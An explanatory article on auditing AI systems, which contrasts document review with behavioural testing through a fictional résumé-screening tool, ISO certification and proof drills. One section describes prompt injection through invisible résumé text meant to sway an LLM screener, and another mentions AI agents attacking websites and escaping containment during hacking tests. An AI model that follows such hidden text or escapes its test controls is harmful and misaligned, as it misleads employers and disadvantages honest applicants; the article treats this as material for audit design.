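# Independent AI auditors: competence, training and the difference between checking documents and testing behaviour

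## What an AI audit is and who orders one

An AI audit checks an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against criteria set in advance, such as a law, a technical standard or a company's public promise. Its vocabulary comes from older kinds of auditing. Accountants audit company books, inspectors audit food plants and aircraft makers, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes general guidance on auditing. AI audits became a prominent political issue in 2026, when governments and the largest AI developers began to promise them, often before anyone had settled what the term covers.

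ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. The auditor examines an organisation, called the auditee, against criteria that may come from a standard, a statute or the auditee's own policies. Evidence is any verifiable information that bears on the criteria. ISO accepts observation, measurement and testing as ways of getting it, so the general idea of an audit is not limited to checking documents. The conclusion is the overall result once the auditor has weighed all the findings.

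The user of an audit report is not always the party that requested the audit, which ISO calls the "audit client". For example, a supplier may commission an audit of its diagnostic software to show the report to hospitals. A hospital then has to decide whether to buy the software based on a report whose scope it did not help choose.

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation checks it, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent body such as a certification firm or a regulator does the checking. By ISO's wording, an outside consultant who runs a company's internal audit on its behalf is still doing a first-party audit. Certification firms count as third parties even though they normally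 charge the companies they certify. Some of the arrangements AI developers made in 2026 are hard to classify this way. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported, for instance, that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of its outside assessors' teams.

Evaluation, certification and accreditation are easily confused with auditing. In AI research, an evaluation usually means giving a system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. The resulting measurement becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a criterion and draws a conclusion. Machine-learning researchers do not always make this distinction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on how much access auditors need, describes AI audits as "structured evaluations" meant to identify risks and improve transparency, and much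 of what policymakers now call auditing is evaluation in this sense. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project that reproduces ISO's vocabulary, notes that such a statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee. An accreditation body assesses whether certifiers and testing laboratories are themselves competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this.

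An audit can therefore end without a certificate, and a certificate may come from a firm that nobody has accredited.

### Three things an audit may examine

"AI audit" can mean an examination of any of three different things. The first is an organisation's management procedures: whether it has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, keeps records, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, provides criteria for this kind of audit. The second is compliance, meaning whether the organisation did what a particular law or its own policy requires. The third is a system's behaviour, meaning what it does with the inputs it receives.

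One kind of audit can miss a problem that another finds. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its procedures require a recruiter to look at every rejection before it is sent. An auditor of management procedures finds the written rule, the name of the person responsible, the training records and a log with a recruiter's initials beside each rejection, and passes the company. A second auditor checks whether the company complies with a law that requires suppliers to publish each year the shares of men and women their software recommends. The company published the figures on time, so it passes again. Then a tester submits pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant's degree comes from a foreign university, and the software ranks that applicant lower in nine out of ten pairs.

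Both auditors applied their criteria correctly. The recruiters had been initialling rejections without reading them, and a law about men and women has no bearing on foreign degrees. The inference also fails in the other direction. If the software had treated every pair alike, the company might still have published nothing, and might have had nobody responsible for noticing when the next month's update changed the rankings. A pass on one object may well make a pass on the others more likely, since careful companies tend to be careful in several ways, but it does not establish that the others would pass.

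### Reading documents and testing behaviour

There are two kinds of AI audit, which differ in the evidence they use. A documentary audit uses records, policies, interviews and the supplier's own test results. A behavioural audit uses what the system does when the auditor runs it or watches it in use. Many audits mix the two, and the proportions matter a great deal to anyone relying on the result.

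The usual complaint about documentary audits is that they become box-ticking exercises, in which the auditor confirms that the required items exist but never finds out whether they work. The weak version of this complaint blames lazy auditors and calls for better ones, while the strong version holds that the problem can arise even when auditors are diligent.

The auditee writes most of the evidence in a documentary audit. Confirming that a policy exists is easy and nearly impossible to get wrong. A claim that the policy works is harder to support and may later prove false, so even a conscientious auditor has reason to check only that the policy exists. The auditee has no reason to object. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations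 assessed only because a law demands it are more likely to do the minimum.

A reviewer can learn a good deal about a bridge from the engineer's drawings, which largely determine it. Documents reveal less about a machine-learning system, because its developers do not write the rules by which it decides. Training produces those rules from data, and the developers often discover what the system does only by running it. Its documentation can therefore be complete, honest and up to date, yet omit a serious fault that nobody who wrote it knew about. A passed audit may also lead buyers to skip checks they would have run themselves, and the supplier can point to the report when something goes wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

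The argument depends mostly on its step about machine learning, which seems right. That step shows that documents cannot establish how a system behaves, but it leaves open whether they can establish anything else worth knowing. Testing can also become a box-ticking exercise if nobody reads the results critically. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two of the state's bills on auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may run tests as a performance to reassure the public, without really wanting to find problems.

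The opposite worry is that tests alone miss how a company trains, monitors and deploys its systems, and people who favour testing sometimes treat it too lightly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance. They call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They also point out that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

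In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked business and government websites while their developers were testing how well they could hack. An auditor who only tested finished products would have missed how the company isolated its test runs, who was watching them and what those people were supposed to do when an agent got out. Questioning the model would not have revealed these facts, nor would it reveal whether the company guards the model against theft. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues would also have audits examine the incentives inside AI companies.

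Test results also apply less widely than their precision suggests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. He still thought some findings were meaningful, and cited what he regards as fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

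Whether an auditor should read documents or run tests depends on the claim being checked. "The software does not mark down foreign degrees" is a claim about behaviour, so the auditor has to run the software. "We would notice within a week if it started to" is a claim about people and procedures. The auditor can test it by planting a fault and waiting, but will also need the company's records. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly on this basis, assigning lower levels of assurance when the auditor relies more on what the company supplies.

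### Who orders audits

In late 2026, demand for AI audits comes from buyers, insurers, legislators and, most visibly, the developers themselves. Buyers order audits of suppliers before or during a contract, as they do in other industries. Insurers and investors look more like potential customers. Brundage and colleagues list them among those who need a way to verify that promised safeguards exist, and urge them to help pay for checks on the quality of audits. Legislators mostly lead others to order audits or lay the groundwork for them, as California did in September with laws on standards for verification organisations and a register of evaluators. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, identifies three US states that have made a start. Among developers, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November,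 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Anthropic had already arranged to embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Demand rose during the year mainly because of the hacking incidents, after which the heads of leading AI companies committed to outside checks. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The signatories are to hire one by the end of December, according to a White House statement that month quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Nearly 30 countries also backed a joint call for independent evaluation.

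The AI auditing trade is young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market for AI assurance at more than 524 companies, about 12,500 jobs and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. The government defines AI assurance as any service that measures, evaluates or communicates how trustworthy an AI system is, including auditing. Third-party firms, which are independent of the companies they check, make up a relatively small portion of the total. The roadmap also mentions an estimate of 161 British assurance firms, from an analysis published in November 2024. The difference is probably due more to how assurance firms are defined than to growth. These figures come from a government that wants the sector to expand and forecasts over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the adoption of AI fall. Even so, the roadmap calls the quality of the goods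 and services on offer "currently unclear".

### What published work calls an audit

The research literature suggests that people use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) is a scoping review, which maps a body of work without pooling its results. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on what they call system integration audits, which look beyond the model to how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with other systems and with their surroundings. They then compared the 58 with the conditions that aerospace audits have to meet: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard or certification scheme, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level.

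The documents met the last condition because the authors had selected them for it, but they did badly on the others. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half used the term "auditor". Responsibility was commonly shared among developers, domain experts and end-users, so that, in the authors' words, "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". The authors concluded that the work resembles evaluation more than formal audit.

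This should worry someone about to commission an audit somewhat less than the headline suggests. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose a method without applying it, so they have no auditor whose independence could be questioned. The review also reports that nearly 75% of the audits take an internal approach, but this looks like the remainder after the 25.9% that discuss the involvement of outside vendors, and a vendor who helps to assemble the records is not an independent auditor. The searches date from November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, which the review acknowledges may under-represent work in industry. The review is decent evidence of what researchers meant by "audit" up to 2024, but weak evidence about the audits that companies buy now.

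The finding on standards is harder to discount. Across 58 documents, Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 distinct approaches and 33 qualities under assessment, from accuracy to trust. Without shared criteria, it is hard to compare one audit with another. Studies also don't always audit what they claim to. One team claimed to have audited AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but by Davis and colleagues' account it measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of true cancers it picks up). That leaves open how the system would perform in a clinic.

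## Turning a supplier's claims into statements that can be checked

An auditor can judge a system only against a criterion that the system could fail. Suppliers seldom write their claims with that in mind, so someone has to rewrite them before the audit starts. Otherwise, a team that sets out to audit a whole system may end up measuring something narrower, as happened with the melanoma classifiers.

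The following case is fictional. An employer buys a tool for screening job applicants. The tool runs on a general language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which the supplier rents from another company. For each applicant it compares the résumé with the job advertisement, writes a short summary for the recruiters, and recommends either rejecting the application or taking it forward. The supplier makes four claims:

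- (a) The tool treats men and women alike.
- (b) It invents qualifications in fewer than 1% of its summaries.
- (c) It ignores instructions hidden in a résumé.
- (d) A recruiter reviews every rejection.

### How a vague claim passes

Suppose the supplier had promised only that the tool is "fair". One auditor might check whether it selects men and women at equal rates, another whether it treats identical résumés identically. A tool can pass the second test and fail the first. If a larger share of the women applying for a post hold the licence it requires, the tool will select women at a higher rate. A supplier that is allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results will usually find one that the tool passes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on the software employers use to process applications, cites earlier research arguing that no single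 metric resolves bias in hiring.

A tool can score well on a well-defined measure of fairness and still be useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms on matched fictitious résumés, then on résumés that did not suit the job. Several platforms that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. A tool that scored applicants at random or rejected everybody would treat men and women alike. An auditor checking claim (a) therefore needs some evidence that the tool can do its job.

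A supplier's claim that its system is "safe" is hard to check because it does not name a harm. A supplier can truthfully claim to have a "human in the loop" when a recruiter approves 300 rejections with one click, so the claim does not show that anyone reviewed each case.

A number does not necessarily make a claim checkable. Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical summaries for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the software has produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counts summaries, that would mean up to about 54 severe errors. If it counts sentences, and a summary has 20 of them, it would mean up to more than 1,000. The buyer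 also needs to know which errors count as severe. Texas alleged that the figure was "likely inaccurate", according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye. Pieces denied any violation, but according to Troutman Pepper (2024), another law firm, the settlement requires it to disclose the definition of any accuracy metric it advertises.

### Rewriting the four claims

A testable statement specifies the version of the tool, the population of inputs, the measure, the threshold, the confidence the auditor must reach, and what counts as a failure. In this example, the version is 4.2, as installed for this employer on 1 June. This version includes the underlying model, the supplier's standing instructions to it, the software that extracts text from résumés, and the cut-off for rejecting applicants.

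The confidence requirement is 95% wherever the auditor works from a sample, meaning that the auditor's procedure has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing a tool that breaches the threshold. This stops a small test from counting in the supplier's favour. For example, if a tool favours the man in 5% of otherwise identical pairs and never favours the woman, an auditor who runs only 20 pairs has a 36% chance of seeing no difference. Under the looser criterion "the audit found no evidence of bias", that tool would often pass because the test was too small.

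Claims that rest on samples need thresholds above zero, since no finite test can show that something never happens. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against the facial-recognition supplier IntelliVision, alleging that it lacked evidence for claims that included "zero gender or racial bias". The proposed order barred such claims without "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024). The thresholds below are illustrative, and the employer should choose its own, ideally before anyone has seen a result.

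**Claim (a).** The auditor takes résumés the employer received in the past year and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The tool passes only if, within every job family, the share of pairs in which it forwards only the man's copy and the share in which it forwards only the woman's differ by less than 2 percentage points.

This design comes from studies of human employers, in which researchers answered real job advertisements with matched fictitious applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies it to language models, with 48,048 male–female pairs built around 6,006 real job postings. The direction of any bias is hard to predict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports widespread findings that language models favour women, but also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered wording of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.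 An average over all jobs could hide opposite biases in different fields. If the tool forwards only the man in 40 of 1,000 engineering pairs and only the woman in 10, it favours men by 3 percentage points. The reverse result in 1,000 care pairs would bring the overall gap to zero.

Changing the names shows only how the tool responds to names. If women's résumés contain more career breaks and the tool scores résumés with breaks lower, comparing the pairs will not reveal this. An employer worried about this should also compare selection rates among its real applicants, then check whether differences in qualifications explain any gap. The summaries matter too, because recruiters read them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes experiments on whether the wording of such summaries changes with the applicant's name.

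**Claim (b).** Fewer than 1% of summaries of the employer's real applications contain a degree, licence, job, skill or length of experience that the résumé does not support. Two readers compare each sampled summary with its résumé, and a third settles disagreements. A summary fails if it contains even one unsupported item.

The supplier set its threshold per summary, so the auditor should count summaries that contain inventions rather than individual invented qualifications. Suppose each summary lists ten qualifications and the tool invents 0.5% of them, independently. The error rate per qualification would be well under 1%, but about 4.9% of summaries would contain an invention. The readers also need rules for borderline cases, such as whether "five years' experience" is an invention when the résumé shows four years and ten months. The claim covers only additions, so a summary that leaves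 out an applicant's nursing licence would pass. The applicant could be rejected because of that omission, so the employer may want a separate statement about omissions.

**Claim (c).** Adding text that a human reader cannot see to a résumé changes the tool's recommendation in the applicant's favour in fewer than 1% of trials. The auditor runs each résumé through the tool with and without the hidden text and compares the recommendations.

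Read literally, the supplier's claim covers only instructions, such as a line telling the tool to rank the applicant first. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text meant to influence screening software in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these insertions contained no explicit instruction and typically added professional content, such as lists of skills. A tool could therefore match the supplier's wording and still be open to most of the hidden text that applicants use.

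The measure here follows *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark that scores an attack by whether the screening outcome changed, rather than by whether hidden text was present. The choice of résumés also matters. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that self-promotional text that added no new qualifications reliably improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the effect collapsed when many did. If Zhang and colleagues' 1% is roughly right, few of the employer's applicants use such text, so the auditor should test mostly on closely matched applicants with a single manipulated résumé among them. A supplier that put hidden text in every résumé of its test would probably get a more flattering result.

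A tool could pass this test simply by rejecting every résumé that contains invisible text. Some of that text is a harmless accident of formatting, so the employer should also limit how many innocent applicants the tool penalises.

**Claim (d).** Before each rejection sent between 1 January and 30 June, a recruiter with the authority to overturn it opened the résumé itself, not only the tool's summary, and recorded a decision. The claim fails if there is even one exception.

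If the logs cover every rejection, the auditor does not need to sample. The remaining uncertainty is whether the logs are complete and accurate, and whether recruiters read the résumés they opened. The rate at which recruiters overturned rejections is some evidence of whether they did. If they overturned none of 5,000, either the tool made very few mistakes or the recruiters were not really reviewing its decisions.

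### Matching claims to evidence

Claims (a) to (c) concern the tool's behaviour and so need tests. For each criterion, Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by auditors about a fictional loan-scoring system, pairs a check of documents or controls with a technical test. For fairness, the auditor checks whether the company has formal fairness policies and also compares approval rates between groups. Pairing them is sensible, but neither can replace the other.

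| Supplier's claim | Evidence that can settle it | Evidence that often stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Treats men and women alike | Paired résumés run through the installed tool, separately for each job family; selection rates among real applicants if the claim extends to outcomes | A fairness policy; the model developer's own bias tests |
| (b) Invents qualifications in fewer than 1% of summaries | Readers' comparison of sampled summaries with the original résumés | An accuracy figure with no definition or unit |
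| (c) Ignores hidden instructions | The same résumés run with and without hidden text, compared by recommendation | A description of the filter; a count of hidden texts it caught |
| (d) A recruiter reviews every rejection | Logs of who opened which résumé and when; observation of recruiters at work | A written policy; training records; a contract clause |

For claim (d), a policy requiring review shows only that the employer has such a policy. Logs show whether recruiters opened the files, provided the auditor checks the logs against other records. Observing recruiters shows what they do after opening a file, but people who know they are being watched tend to read more carefully, so the auditor should compare the observed sessions with logs from ordinary weeks.

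### The model, the product and the people

All of these statements depend on where the auditor draws the boundary of the system. It could plausibly go in at least three places: around the language model, around the product the supplier has built on it, or around the product and the recruiters who use it.

With claim (c), for example, testing the model alone on clean text would tell the employer little, because white text on a white page reaches the model only if the product's text-extraction software picks it up. The product might also strip out invisible text first, protecting a model that such text would mislead. The test would then make the product look worse than it is.

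Claim (d) has a different problem, because the supplier is making a promise about its customer's staff. At most, the supplier can promise that the software blocks a rejection until someone opens the résumé, and an auditor can test that in a few minutes by trying to reject a candidate without opening it. The employer is responsible for whether recruiters actually review résumés. Claim (a) can also depend on the customer's staff. If the tool treats men and women alike but recruiters overturn rejections mostly for men, the product would pass an audit and the hiring process would still discriminate.

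### What a scope statement should contain

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, offer a detailed list of what an auditor should settle in advance. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and then surveyed 128 practitioners, whose comments led them to add a 44th. Their requirement on scope has seven parts, which for the résumé tool might read as follows:

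- The claim: the four rewritten statements, with their thresholds.
- The system boundary: version 4.2 with its model, instructions, text extraction and cut-off, plus the recruiters for claim (d).
- Types of disturbance: changed names, hidden text, poor scans.
- Failure modes: a changed recommendation, an unsupported qualification, a rejection nobody opened.
- Deployment contexts: English-language applications for the employer's engineering and care jobs.
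- Assumptions: for instance, that recruiters see the same screens as the auditor.
- Exclusions, with reasons: video interviews, because the employer does not hold them.

Only claim (c) is directly about robustness, but the list applies fairly easily to the other three. The 44th requirement, which covers models, data and services from outside companies, is particularly relevant. It would have the auditor assess how the system could be affected if any of these failed or changed, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. An auditor who cannot examine the rented language model can still test the tool, but should not offer an opinion on how the model would behave in another product.

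The practitioners' support for the list is weaker evidence than it looks. About 81% of their ratings agreed with the requirements, but agreement varied only from 72% to 88% across the 43 they rated, which suggests that respondents endorsed nearly anything reasonable. The response rate was 8.31%, 57% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. The list is best treated as a careful reading of the literature, and it is useful to the employer because each item rules out a way of passing undeservedly.

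### When the supplier sets the scope

Suppose the supplier writes the scope instead. It chooses résumés from software engineers, which the tool handles well, and leaves out those from care workers. It limits claim (c) to explicit instructions and has the auditor test the model through a plain text window, without the text-extraction software. The auditor works honestly and the tool passes. The report is accurate, but the employer, which hires mostly care workers, learns almost nothing about its own use of the tool.

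The supplier should not be shut out altogether, because it knows best where the tool is likely to break and may have sound reasons for some exclusions. The employer can best protect itself by requiring a written reason for each exclusion and supplying the test résumés itself. Compact advises auditors to adapt criteria to each system and to use professional judgement rather than a checklist. That seems right during planning, but an auditor who adapts the criteria after seeing the results is as free to decide what counts as a pass as the supplier that promised a "fair" tool.

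### When the tool changes after the audit

An audit result applies only to the version the auditor examined. If the supplier's product runs on a language model rented from another company, that company may replace the model while the product is still labelled version 4.2, and the employer may not notice. The employer should therefore record the model's version as well as the product's, and require notice of changes by contract.

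A new model could improve or worsen the results for claims (a) to (c). It can also undermine claim (d), even if the recruiters change nothing. If the updated tool rejects three times as many applicants, the same recruiters have a third of the time for each review, and a review process that worked before the update may become a formality.

Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, though one of their respondents cautioned against repeating it after every minor one. It is reasonable to decide how often to repeat each check by how much work it takes. The employer can rerun the name and hidden-text tests automatically after any update to the model, the instructions, the text extraction or the cut-off. Checking summaries takes readers' time, so a smaller sample may have to do between full audits. Observing recruiters again makes sense when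 their screens or workload change. Moving the tool to a new job family or language calls for a new audit scope, even if the software is unchanged, because the original test covered a different population.

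## Reviewing documents and controls

Claim (d), that a recruiter reviews every rejection, is the only one of the résumé tool's four claims that an auditor can settle mainly from records and interviews. Suppose the employer's written policy requires a recruiter to read the résumé before confirming any rejection the tool recommends. Suppose the employer also reports that recruiters confirmed 5,000 rejections between January and June, with an average review time of 48 seconds. A careful auditor starts with the policy and works towards the raw data behind those figures.

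### From the policy to the raw data

The auditor first reads the policy to find out what has to happen for it to work. The policy should make clear who reviews a rejection by the tool, what that person must look at, whether they can overturn it, and where they record the decision. If it only asks recruiters to "consider" each rejection, the auditor can't tell whether anyone has breached it. The auditor also asks for earlier versions, because the rule in force in February may differ from the one now on the company's intranet.

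The auditor then interviews the people the policy names, including the recruiters who do the reviews as well as the manager who describes them. "Show me the last one you did" and "What happens when 400 are waiting on a Monday?" are more useful questions than "Do you review every rejection?", which has an obvious right answer, because they are harder to answer from the policy alone. It helps to see recruiters separately and without their manager. One of them might mention that the résumé opens automatically in a side window whenever she selects an applicant, in which case the log will record an opened résumé for every rejection, whether or not anyone looked at it.

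The third step is to trace a few real cases from start to finish: the application, the text the tool extracted, its summary and recommendation, the recruiter's decision, and the email to the applicant. How the auditor picks the cases matters more than how many there are. Cases picked from the review log will all have a review, because a rejection that skipped review never entered the log. The auditor should instead start from the mail server's list of rejection emails and work back. If the server sent 5,120 and the log holds 5,000 reviews, 120 applicants may have received a rejection that nobody reviewed. Claim (d) fails unless the employer can explain the difference, for instance by showing that some emails were duplicates.

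Next, the auditor repeats the control independently, a step called reperformance. An experienced recruiter from outside the company reads 100 of the rejected résumés without seeing the tool's recommendation. Suppose the employer's own recruiters overturned 10 of the tool's 5,010 recommendations to reject, or 0.2%, while the outsider would have taken 8 of the 100 forward. The gap is a warning sign, but recruiters often disagree about the same résumé, so a second outside reader helps. The auditor can then concentrate on applicants whom both outsiders would have taken forward, and on plain mistakes, such as a rejection for lacking a licence that the résumé lists.

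Finally, the auditor recomputes a reported figure from the raw data. Suppose the log contains 4,900 reviews of about 6 seconds each and 100 in which the résumé stayed open for about 35 minutes, probably because the recruiter was doing something else. The mean is (4,900 × 6 + 100 × 2,100) ÷ 5,000, or about 48 seconds. The employer calculated the mean correctly, but it is much longer than the typical review, which took about 6 seconds.

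### What a six-second review shows

A recruiter reading at 240 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speed, can read 24 words in six seconds, and most résumés run to several hundred. The employer might reply that recruiters skim and that some rejections are obvious. Six seconds may be enough if a job requires a nursing licence and the résumé's licence section is empty. The auditor can check this by sorting the review times by reason for rejection. If rejections for "limited relevant experience" also took six seconds, that explanation does not account for them.

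The log measures how long a file was open, so it is much better at showing that a review did not happen than that one did. Two seconds is too short to read a résumé, but a file open for three minutes may have been read carefully or left open during a phone call. The auditor should not announce a minimum time, because reviewers would probably start keeping files open just long enough to meet it. Other patterns are harder to explain away, such as one recruiter confirming 300 rejections in half an hour, or confirming rejections while on leave.

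Claim (d), as rewritten, requires a recruiter to have opened the résumé and recorded a decision. Here the software opened the résumé, so the auditor cannot tell from the log whether a recruiter did. The auditor should report that, along with the times, but should not add a minimum reading time, because the criterion did not include one. The employer can add one before the next audit or, better, have recruiters record a reason for each rejection that refers to something in the résumé.

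### Good design and working in practice

Auditors distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that works in practice. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the failure it is meant to address when people carry it out as written. It works in practice, or "operates effectively", if people did carry it out that way throughout the period under audit.

The employer's review is reasonably well designed but barely operates. Other controls operate as written but are badly designed. If the policy had told recruiters to read the tool's summary, and they had spent two minutes on each one, they would have followed the policy exactly. They would still have missed any licence that the summary left out, however carefully they read.

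An auditor can often judge a control's design from the policy and one traced case, but needs cases from across the whole audit period to judge its operation. A review that worked in January may have lapsed in April when two recruiters left. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists information that auditors inside AI companies may need, including policies, organisation charts, control designs, interviews, incident records, code and logs. Policies and control designs mostly help in judging design, and auditors need the rest to judge operation. The paper notes that access to technical information improves assurance but increases security risk, which gives companies a legitimate reason to hand over policies more readily than logs.

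The people who carry out a control can also weaken it. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, advises accounting firms on their own use of AI in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). It says that human approval of an AI system's next step may be a poor safeguard if the approver misunderstands the task, lacks relevant technical knowledge or shows automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Recruiters who see the tool's recommendation before the résumé are prone to the same bias, even if they then read the whole résumé.

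### The proof drill

In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review), Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes a cheap test of whether an organisation's records are usable. In a proof drill, an organisation must reconstruct one recent AI-influenced decision within a set time, using records that an outsider can check. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations run exercises because a written plan does not show whether anyone is ready to carry it out.

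Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints. A reviewer asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart. But it has no timestamped record linking the complaint to the tool's output, any human review and the final routing, so the reviewer has to rely on the firm's account of what probably happened.

His case file has four parts. For an applicant whom the employer rejected on 14 March, they might be:

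- What happened: the résumé as it arrived, the tool's output, the recruiter's decision and any edits, and the rejection email, all with times.
- The system in force: the model, instructions and cut-off on 14 March, with approvals for important changes. If version 4.2 went live on 1 June, its settings are the wrong ones.
- The inputs that shaped the result, and where they came from: here, chiefly the job advertisement and the text the tool extracted from the résumé.
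- Responsibility and follow-up: who owned the review, what checks took place, monitoring data for the period, and the reasons for any important changes made afterwards.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses, with the window depending on risk and context. He treats a failed drill as a sign of a gap in the organisation's controls that should be fixed and retested, not as proof of wrongdoing. To limit paperwork, he would apply the drill only where the AI's output changed a consequential step. A recommendation to reject an applicant is a clear example.

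He reports no trial of the method, but it seems useful, particularly for a buyer who cannot afford a full audit. The auditor should choose the case, since the organisation would offer its best-documented one. A successful drill shows that the records exist and are consistent, not that the decision was sound. The employer could produce a perfect file for a decision reviewed in six seconds. A short deadline makes it harder, but not impossible, to write missing records after the fact, so it helps to compare the file with something the organisation does not control, such as the email in the applicant's inbox.

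### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI management standard. Certification follows the same process as for ISO's other main management standards, such as the one on information security, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The process has two stages, which roughly match the distinction between design and operation.

In stage 1, the certifier reviews the management system's scope, policies, plans for handling risks and AI impact assessments. It also reads the Statement of Applicability, where the organisation lists the controls it has adopted from the standard and justifies its selection. Sprinto's *External audit stage 1* puts this at one or two days, and the organisation must deal with any areas of concern before stage 2. In stage 2, the certifier uses records, samples and interviews to check whether the organisation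 has put the system into practice, according to Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?*. Both firms sell compliance services, but their accounts are consistent. If a company lists a control against bias, the auditor looks for proof such as bias test results, according to InfosecTrain, a training company. The certifier withholds the certificate until the company has fixed any major failure to meet the standard. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of certifiers.

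A certificate therefore means that a certifier found the management system documented, implemented and operating as the standard requires, the test described in Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification Review*. It does not show that the model's outputs are accurate or fair, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate or gap between men and women. The résumé tool's supplier could test for bias every quarter, find that the tool favours men by 3 percentage points, record the result, assess the risk and schedule a fix for next year. The supplier could plausibly keep its certificate while failing claim (a). An auditor who asks for bias test results in stage 2 is mainly checking whether the company ran the tests and acted on them.

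A supplier that tests regularly and follows up is probably more likely to find its own faults, so the certificate has some value, which depends partly on its scope. BSI, a certifier, notes that a company's information-security certificate does not automatically extend to AI, and that producers, providers and users of AI have distinct responsibilities. The employer should ask for the scope statement and check that it covers the résumé tool. Even if it does, the certificate applies to the supplier's procedures and not to how the employer's recruiters use the tool.

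### What only records and interviews can show

Some facts about an AI system, such as where its training data came from, leave little trace in its outputs, so an auditor has to get them from files and people. A tester can sometimes get a language model to reproduce a passage it was trained on. This shows that the developer used the passage, but not whether the developer had permission or what else the data contained. To find that out, the auditor needs to see contracts and download records and talk to the people who assembled the data. With the résumé tool, the supplier may be unable to provide these records, because it rents the model from a company that keeps them to itself.

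Testing an AI system cannot reveal which tests the supplier ran but never published. An auditor can look for them in test logs and bills for computing time, then ask the staff who ran them what happened to the results.

Testers can also easily miss past incidents, because they usually see a system after its developer has repaired it. Customer complaints and support tickets might show that for nine days in February the résumé tool rejected every applicant who sent a scanned image. The repaired tool would handle scans correctly, but the employer would want to know how long the fault went unnoticed and who noticed it.

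Records and interviews can also show who could stop a release. Gomez and colleagues would have auditors examine release gates, the points at which someone must approve a model before its release, and the controls on overriding them. An organisation chart may show that the head of safety has a veto, but auditors learn more by asking for the last release she delayed, reading the minutes and asking her what happened next. If nobody can remember one, the veto may not work in practice.

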